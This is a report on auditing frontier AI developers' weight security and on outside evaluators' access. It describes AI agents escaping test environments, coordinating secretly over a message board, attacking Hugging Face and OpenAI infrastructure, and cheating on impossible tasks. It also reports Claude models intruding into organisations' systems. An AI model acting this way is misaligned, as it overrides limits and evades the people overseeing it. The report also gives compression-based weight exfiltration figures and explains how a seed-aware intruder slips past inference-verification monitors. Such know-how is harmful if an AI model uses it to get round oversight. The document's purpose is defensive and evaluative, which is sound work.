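Model weights are much larger than most data that thieves steal from companies, which gives the defender time. If a model has P parameters stored at b bits each, and data can leave at r bytes per second, sending the weights out takes P × b / (8 × r) seconds.

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, or 10 days under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day.

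Compression shortens these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that developers compress models so that they still run quickly, while a thief can accept a copy that needs repair before it works. They replaced groups of weights with rough approximations, then trained the damaged model a little to recover its abilities. This allowed much stronger compression. The times for the example model would be:

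| Bits per parameter | Size | At 10 MB per second | At 100 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1,000 GB | 28 hours | 10 days |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 10 hours | 3.8 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 4 hours | 1.4 days |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 21 minutes | 3 hours |

The evidence for the smaller sizes comes from small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores roughly 25%. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, it scored 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model had only a twentieth as much training to repair the damage from compression, so a thief who did more of this training might recover more of the lost accuracy. Brown and colleagues also found that a 70-billion-parameter model's weights could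 be approximated closely at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

An auditor can treat 144 gigabytes as a cautious planning figure and 12.5 gigabytes as an untested worst case. A frontier model that still passed MMLU after compression might have lost the ability to carry out long tasks, and that ability may be why someone wanted to steal it.

A daily cap on outgoing data has to apply to the company's total. If 100 servers hold the weights and each may send 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls them all could send 10 terabytes a day. The auditor should also examine exceptions to the cap, because a developer has to send whole models to its cloud providers and a thief could try to use the same route.

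A slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the defender notices with probability p each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues model the theft of a system about the size of GPT-4 by a thief who has to hide the weights in ordinary text replies. On their assumptions, the full model would take 6,000 days to send, and a version compressed 32-fold would take 188. With p at 0.1%, their assumed value, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. Raising p to 1% would cut the chance of stealing the compressed version to 15%, so better detection can offset much of the thief's gain from compression.

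Images make the problem worse because they contain far more data than text. If each user in the calculation also received one image a day, the 188 days would fall to less than four. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that less data has to leave the more sensitive machines.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress made the compressed version only 3% to 10% larger. A hidden watermark looked more useful. It identifies each copy of the weights, for example by data centre and date, and it survived further training in their experiment. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could help investigators trace a leaked copy. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

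### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer has to keep open the connection that sends the model's answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers by changing some of the model's word choices, and the text might still look normal to a reader or a filter.

The developer can check for tampering with a model's answers by computing them again. The software draws each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate trusted computer can repeat the draw and should nearly always get the same token. Small rounding differences between computers cause some mismatches, so the check has to distinguish these from tampering.

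*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much hidden data could pass such a check. For one open model with 30 billion parameters, the amount was less than 0.5% of the traffic. If servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief could take less than 5 gigabytes a day undetected, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

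Combining this result with Brown and colleagues' gives a time of only 29 days for the 144-gigabyte version, at 5 gigabytes a day. A cap of 100 gigabytes on the same traffic would extend that to 288 days, so a developer has good reason to use both defences.

These figures hold only if the rest of the system is sound. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs are complete and nobody can alter them, that the checking computer is secure, and that the intruder can't predict which answers it will check. They also assume that the weights can't leave by another route, such as an employee's laptop. An auditor should test each assumption separately. The auditor should also measure the false-alarm rate, because it is given as 1% in the paper's abstract and 0.01% in its introduction.

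Even a low rate causes trouble when a developer checks millions of answers, because honest traffic will eventually trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor asks whether each answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. It then multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by

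1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if there is such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For honest answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't rise on average. If tampering raised the share of answers with a mismatch to 40%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

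The monitor raises an alarm at 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 200 on honest traffic is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The full version averages seven such scores and adjusts λ as it runs. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the prompts and software stay similar to those used to set q, so the developer has to recalibrate the monitor after a major change.

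Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models. It caught every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tried Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 method, with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That rule missed all of these simpler leaks and raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine alarms over time, so this result counts against only one way of using their method.

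An intruder who knows the seed can make the changes look more like rounding errors. On one model, the new monitor caught none of these slower leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, sending 144 gigabytes would take about 38 trillion tokens. One server producing a billion tokens a day would take more than a century to generate that many, but a company's servers producing a trillion a day in total would take about 38 days. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. An auditor should therefore check that the servers that answer customers hold no valuable keys and that the seeds are well protected.

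Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both studies, so at least one leading developer is interested in the method. An auditor would still have to ask whether Anthropic uses it.

### Attacking the defences

In a penetration test, hired testers try to break in and report how far they got. To test the security of model weights, the auditor should commission one test that starts outside the company and another that starts with an ordinary employee's account. The second is often better value, because the testers don't spend most of their time gaining initial access, which a patient attacker will probably manage eventually.

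An insider exercise tests people as well as software. An employee, with the knowledge of a few executives, gives a colleague a poor reason to approve access to the weights, or tries to copy files after hours. Testers can try to steal a dummy file that has the same protections as the real weights but contains random numbers, so that a successful theft does no harm. They should also try a 144-gigabyte dummy, because an alarm set for a terabyte might not go off if someone copies a compressed model.

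Such tests can find ways into an AI company through other companies' software. Cathedral, a security startup, entered some of Anthropic's business systems and reported this to Anthropic in early October 2026. Its researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

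The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic told The Washington Post that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems but had not accessed source code or weights. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," it said, adding that it had cut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's article, Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

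The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral also stands to gain from the publicity. It was set up to win US government contracts for AI-driven cyber operations, Jeans reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings, called them serious and thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

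One successful break-in is enough to show that this route existed. It also shows that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity, but not how much it missed. The test is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because the published accounts don't make clear whether Cathedral tried to reach them or how far it could have got with more time. A company can separate its weights from its sales and personnel systems, so Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs's claim to TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with" is too strong for weights. An auditor could test that separation by starting from the accounts Cathedral reached and trying to get to a dummy file.

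Repairs also need testing. Until someone tries the same attack again, the only evidence that a flaw has been fixed is the supplier's written statement, which is the weakest kind of evidence.

OpenAI has had this problem too. According to Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic*, researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026 through flaws in its developer community. The article reports that OpenAI paid them a reward and that the models themselves were not breached.

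### Testing detection and response

Staff should be able to notice a theft and cut off access before the transfer finishes. Suppose they need 24 hours to notice and two more to cut off access. If the transfer runs at 10 megabytes per second, the staff would stop the theft of the uncompressed example model with about two hours to spare, but a thief would finish copying the 144-gigabyte version 22 hours before they cut off access.

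Real responses have sometimes been slower than that. OpenAI took roughly a week after the reported escape of its agents to recognise that they were behind the activity at Hugging Face, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. In a week, a thief could send the compressed model under either limit in the example.

Anthropic's first cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems dated back to April, but the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin reviewing its logs on 23 July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions either. The auditor should therefore ask which log entries alert someone within minutes, and which ones nobody reads unless something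 else goes wrong.

Exercises should come without warning, including at night and at weekends. The auditor should record when the first alert appeared, when a person read it and when the access ended. The auditor should also ask whether the person on duty at night may shut down a service that customers are using, or needs an executive's approval first.

A handful of exercises can't show that detection is reliable. If staff catch all five attempted thefts, they could still be missing up to 45% of similar attempts, at 95% confidence. Smaller automated tests, such as copying a marked file every day at a random time, can narrow that range with little effort, but only for simple thefts.

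### When to repeat the audit

A finding about the security of model weights should have an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. The list should include a new cloud provider, a new group of people or agents with access, a change to the software that runs the model, and any break-in. A much more capable model should also trigger a review, even if nothing else has changed.

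The auditor need not repeat the whole audit after every change. If the developer adds a cloud provider, for example, the auditor can update the list of copies of the weights, check that provider's controls and repeat the exercises that involve it. An internal audit team can watch for such changes between outside audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) favours combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, partly because the company can then give different people different levels of access to sensitive information. This is useful in security audits because the full findings would help someone trying to steal the weights.

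### Published security audits

Published outside reviews cover parts of this procedure. METR published a brief independent investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, according to The State of AI. METR and Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and a METR employee tested Anthropic's by attacking it. These reviews are relevant to whether a developer would notice an agent stealing weights, but none tested whether a specified attacker could steal them.

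Developers may show other audits only to customers or governments, so the public record may understate how much testing takes place. The methods are also still under development. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance, and specifications for the most demanding attack exercises second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, the security firm that employs some of the paper's authors, sells both audits and attack exercises. SiliconANGLE and PBS report that it also developed Anthropic's hacking-test environments and then helped review what went wrong in them. Its knowledge of the environments was useful for that review, but a security audit needs an auditor who did not build the system.

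Developers could publish more than they do without helping thieves. The State of AI argues that an auditor working under a non-disclosure agreement can check a company's claim without publishing the details of an attack, as happens with defence contractors and drug makers. A public summary could name the attacker, the date, the places where the copies in scope were held, and the controls that withstood an exercise. It should also give the number of serious flaws not yet fixed, even if their descriptions stay secret until they are.

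## Giving auditors access without creating leaks or losing independence

An auditor checking whether a model has a hidden aim may need to read the same weights and activations that a thief would want to copy. This access adds people who could be bribed and machines that could be broken into, so a white-box audit can weaken the security that its own findings depend on.

The risk added by giving auditors access to a model's weights depends mostly on how well their accounts and machines are protected. Suppose 40 employees can read the weights, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking them or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3.9%. Six auditors working to the same standard would raise it to 4.5%. Six auditors on poorly protected laptops, with a 1-in-100 chance each, would raise it to 9.5%. A developer therefore has good reason to insist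 that auditors use its machines, but less reason to object to giving a few more people access.

Companies can also use security as an excuse to refuse scrutiny. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. The difficulty is partly real, since an auditor may need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property in order to judge a risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, replies in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that reviewers already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

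An auditor who is refused access can help judge the refusal by finding out whether the company's own staff have that access. If employees who do similar risk assessments have it, the company has already accepted the risk for them, and the auditor can offer to work under the same controls. If nobody has it, the refusal is more believable. Negotiating separately over what the auditor may see and what the auditor may publish also helps, because secrets left out of the public report can still inform its conclusions.

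### Four ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What could leak | Who could tamper with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special API | Get logits, activations or fine-tuning without holding the weights | Details of the model's design; the auditor's questions | The developer, by answering from a different model |
| Work on site on company machines | Read logs, code and transcripts, and sometimes run models | Whatever the auditor remembers or copies; the auditor's methods | The developer, by choosing which files to provide |
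| Secure enclave | Run an agreed program on weights that stay hidden | Whatever the agreed output contains, or more if the hardware has a flaw | The developer, by loading a different model; anyone who can compromise the hardware |
| Embedded evaluators | Follow leads for weeks or months and talk to staff | Plans and unpublished research, as well as the above | The developer, by choosing the team or the people it meets |

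**A special API** suits work with probes and fine-tuning, but the data it returns can reveal secret details of the model's design and weights. In most language models, the last step multiplies the final vector h by a fixed grid of weights W to get the logits, z = Wh. If h has 8,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 columns of W. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete lists can work out the length of h and much about W. The developer can prevent most of this by returning only the probabilities of tokens that the auditor names and by limiting the number of requests.

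Activations are also bulky. At two bytes per entry, one layer's activations for a million tokens would fill 16 gigabytes, and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in that much traffic. The auditor can more safely send the probe to the developer, whose server runs it and returns one score per reply. The auditor then has to trust the server, but can test it by adding a probe for something obvious, such as whether the text is in French.

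**Work on site** keeps files inside the building. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA. Evaluators can still remember what they saw, and the companies worry that they might take secrets to a rival. Secrets can also leak to the developer. If its administrators can read the auditor's laptop, they can read private test questions, and the company could train its next model on them. An auditor should keep some tests off the company's machines and run them through an ordinary customer account.

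Auditors also need confidentiality rules. METR published its high-level approach to protecting confidential access and information in February 2026. It applies such rules in its agreements with developers, under which its staff use company devices and let the company check a report for secrets before publication.

**A secure enclave** uses confidential computing to stop even the computer's owner from reading the data while a program runs. For an audit, the developer and auditor first agree on a test program. The chip computes and signs a hash of the program, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Each side checks the signature before releasing the key to its own encrypted data (the developer's weights or the auditor's test questions). The program runs inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result.

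Only the result leaves the enclave, so the auditor and developer should agree on its maximum size. If each run can release at most 10 kilobytes, an auditor would need 100 million runs to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. The auditor should also ask for a hash of the weights in the enclave, to compare with the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use. Otherwise the developer could load a better-behaved model for the audit.

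OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without revealing it, piloted this kind of arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot was a proof of concept, not an audit of a frontier model. AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 is better evidence that mutual secrecy is practical, because it used a commercial model. Enclaves work well for a fixed test that an auditor wants to run many times, but they are awkward for an investigation, where the auditor needs a new program to follow up each surprising result and both sides have to review it. They also give no access to staff or company records.

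**Embedded evaluators** can follow such leads because they work inside the company for weeks or months. They also see the most secrets and depend most on the company's cooperation, so the terms of their agreements matter more than the technology.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

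Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors.

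| Agreement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited | Anthropic must approve it |
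| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, over four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and reward | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
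| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

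METR can look into Anthropic's practices generally, whereas each assessor at OpenAI has a defined topic. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment in METR's alignment assessment proposal. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

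The companies also set different rules for auditors talking to employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Boise State Public Radio reports that at OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to people on an approved list and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Under those terms, an employee is unlikely to tell Apollo about a manager's mistake.

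Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. As a partial remedy, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

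*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out unusually full terms for the pilot. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

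Sending the full findings to that committee is a useful safeguard, because someone other than OpenAI's managers can see what the managers redacted. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it can't replace an outside reader. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend as a security measure. It prevents Transluce from publishing even a general warning about a model that OpenAI's staff may already be using, although such a warning wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

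Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. METR's standard policy also lets it accept free API credits but not payment. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the agreements at length, thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's research may help OpenAI train safer models, but it deserves less weight than an independent audit.

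### The criticism and the replies

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that it chose capable assessors, but object that it promised more than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", which could cover a great deal. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce, which has no such dispute with OpenAI, also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

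Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, says auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had made the promise. Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening, and "nobody had a good answer". Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors.

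OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company told NPR it had a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may see source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

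Both sides can be right, because deep access to one training run helps auditors judge that run but is little help in judging the company. Mowshowitz identifies a more serious gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. To check this, an auditor would need to compare written policies with internal decisions and messages, but the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack.

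Anthropic's agreement with METR is better on most of these points, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and a company can decline to renew an arrangement it dislikes. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs raises a practical problem with broad access in Global Security Mag: "employee-level access means employee-level volume", so six people may spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He would watch whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

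Readers can't check redacted evidence, even when the evaluator can object to the redactions, as METR could in its October assessment of Anthropic. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance to let a second independent reader see the redacted passages and publish only a judgement on whether they support the conclusion.

### The Hugging Face investigation as a test of access terms

The investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how such terms affect the findings. The agents found a way to communicate with one another before they escaped from OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake and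 were looking for ways to cheat.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of the seven covered whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training produced the behaviour.

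In late July, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its conditions are a useful standard for comparison.

| METR's condition | What the three researchers had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, almost all from one week |
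| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

#### Time and data

OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, from 29 to 31 July, and gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample is good for reconstructing the attack but could leave out agents that planned or helped without breaking into anything. The researchers raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts they already had.

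If the researchers had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have missed how the agents had organised themselves. Until the third visit, they thought a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day.

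The researchers also checked how complete their data was, which any auditor working with a company's files should do. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They were less able to check whether agents had altered the records. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on a system that hosted it. The researchers considered tampering with the board unlikely but could not rule it out.

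Even with enough data, the three researchers could not read it all, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and the three had at most 18 working days between them. They gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the agents analysing it. Wijk and colleagues took some time to notice mistakes the analysis agents had made, and expect that others remain.

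An auditor in this position should use a different developer's model for at least part of the analysis. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's servers would create a security problem. Running an openly available model on the company's own machines would avoid that problem, though the model might be less capable.

#### The missing model

OpenAI did not let the researchers query the main model. It said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That makes the refusal more credible than if employees had still been using the model. But the researchers had only the agents' past reasoning to explain the agents' behaviour, and could not change the instructions to see whether the model would attack again. Developers could make such tests possible by agreeing, before any incident, to preserve the model and run it for investigators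 in a sealed environment under supervision.

#### Redaction and independence

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 publicly, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

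OpenAI agreed to weaker disclosure terms for the review of its monitoring system, conducted over the same weeks. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose its redactions. Both reviews involved the same evaluators and company, so the difference came from what they had negotiated.

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 in free API credits. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, so an evaluator described as "unpaid" may still have received a large contribution from the company. The credits probably created less pressure than the need for future access. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting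 and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Their openness about this is a reason to trust them more, but any evaluator that a company can decline to invite again would face the same pressure.

#### What remained unexamined

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, thinks the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the incident. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Shlegeris considers more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it learned to support future investigations better.

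OpenAI covered the wider incident in its own technical report, including the activity against its infrastructure and its plan of action. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that report was 37 pages long, while the outside researchers wrote 91 pages on their narrower questions. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The public therefore has independent evidence about one week of an incident that lasted about two months, and must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account for the rest.

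In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The outside investigation can neither support nor refute that allegation, because the agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### What an audit report should state

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so an audit report should describe the conditions of the work in enough detail for readers to judge how much to trust its findings.

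The audit report should list the model versions, data, systems and people that the auditor could reach, and who selected them. It should also list what the auditor asked for and did not get, with the company's reason. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, lists the non-public evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

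Readers need to know how many tests and repeat runs the auditor did, how the auditor chose the samples, and how often the graders made mistakes. If AI agents did the analysis, the auditor should name the model in the report and state how much of its work people checked. The auditor should also list the days available for testing separately from the days spent negotiating and writing, because only the testing days show how much the auditor could investigate.

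An audit report should include a single statement of whether the company redacted anything important to the conclusions and whether the auditor was free to disclose any redactions. If an agreement forbids the auditor from disclosing them, readers can infer little from the auditor's silence. METR used such a statement for all four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

An audit report should disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest, including payment, free computing, earlier joint projects, investments, job offers and hopes of future work. For example, Apollo had worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming before agreeing to assess its models. That experience probably makes Apollo a better assessor, but readers should know that it may be judging methods it helped to test.

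A summary of security findings can usually give the type and severity of each weakness while keeping the details of an attack secret. It may be reasonable to delay even this summary until the company has fixed the weaknesses. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The auditor and the company should agree on a deadline in advance, because otherwise a slow repair could delay the report indefinitely.

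Changes to the model or its security can void an audit's conclusions, and so can edits to a document that the auditor reviewed. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

For an invented audit, the whole statement might take no more than a paragraph:

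> Three auditors tested version 4.1 for 20 business days in March, with and without its filters. They could fine-tune the model and read its reasoning, but the company refused access to activations, citing security. The company chose the five employees they interviewed. The company paid no fee but provided $50,000 of computing. It removed two passages from the report, one of which was important to the finding on cyberattacks. The auditors found one serious flaw in the storage of the weights and have confirmed the repair. These conclusions lapse if the company retrains the model, gives it new tools, relaxes a filter or stores the weights with another provider, and in any case after six months.

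## What laws and voluntary agreements require

An auditor who works by a developer's invitation can lose access at any time unless the law requires the developer to provide it. In early December 2026, no American law in force required a developer to let an outsider audit a frontier model. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from 2028. The European Union already has stronger powers, though it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

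| Instrument | Must an outsider audit? | Access | Security for weights | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, in force | Not under the Act alone; usually, for companies that signed the code | Enough for the test, sometimes including internals; the European Commission can demand more | "Adequate" protection; signatories name the attackers they aim to stop | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
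| California's SB 53, in force | No | None | The developer publishes its own practices and follows them | No penalty for refusing an audit |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | No | None | None | No penalty for refusing an audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | None | Similar to SB 53 | No penalty for refusing an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Similar to SB 53, but an auditor checks compliance | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
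| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, by voluntary promise | Not specified | None | No penalty |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware that holds them. The Act itself does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

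The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

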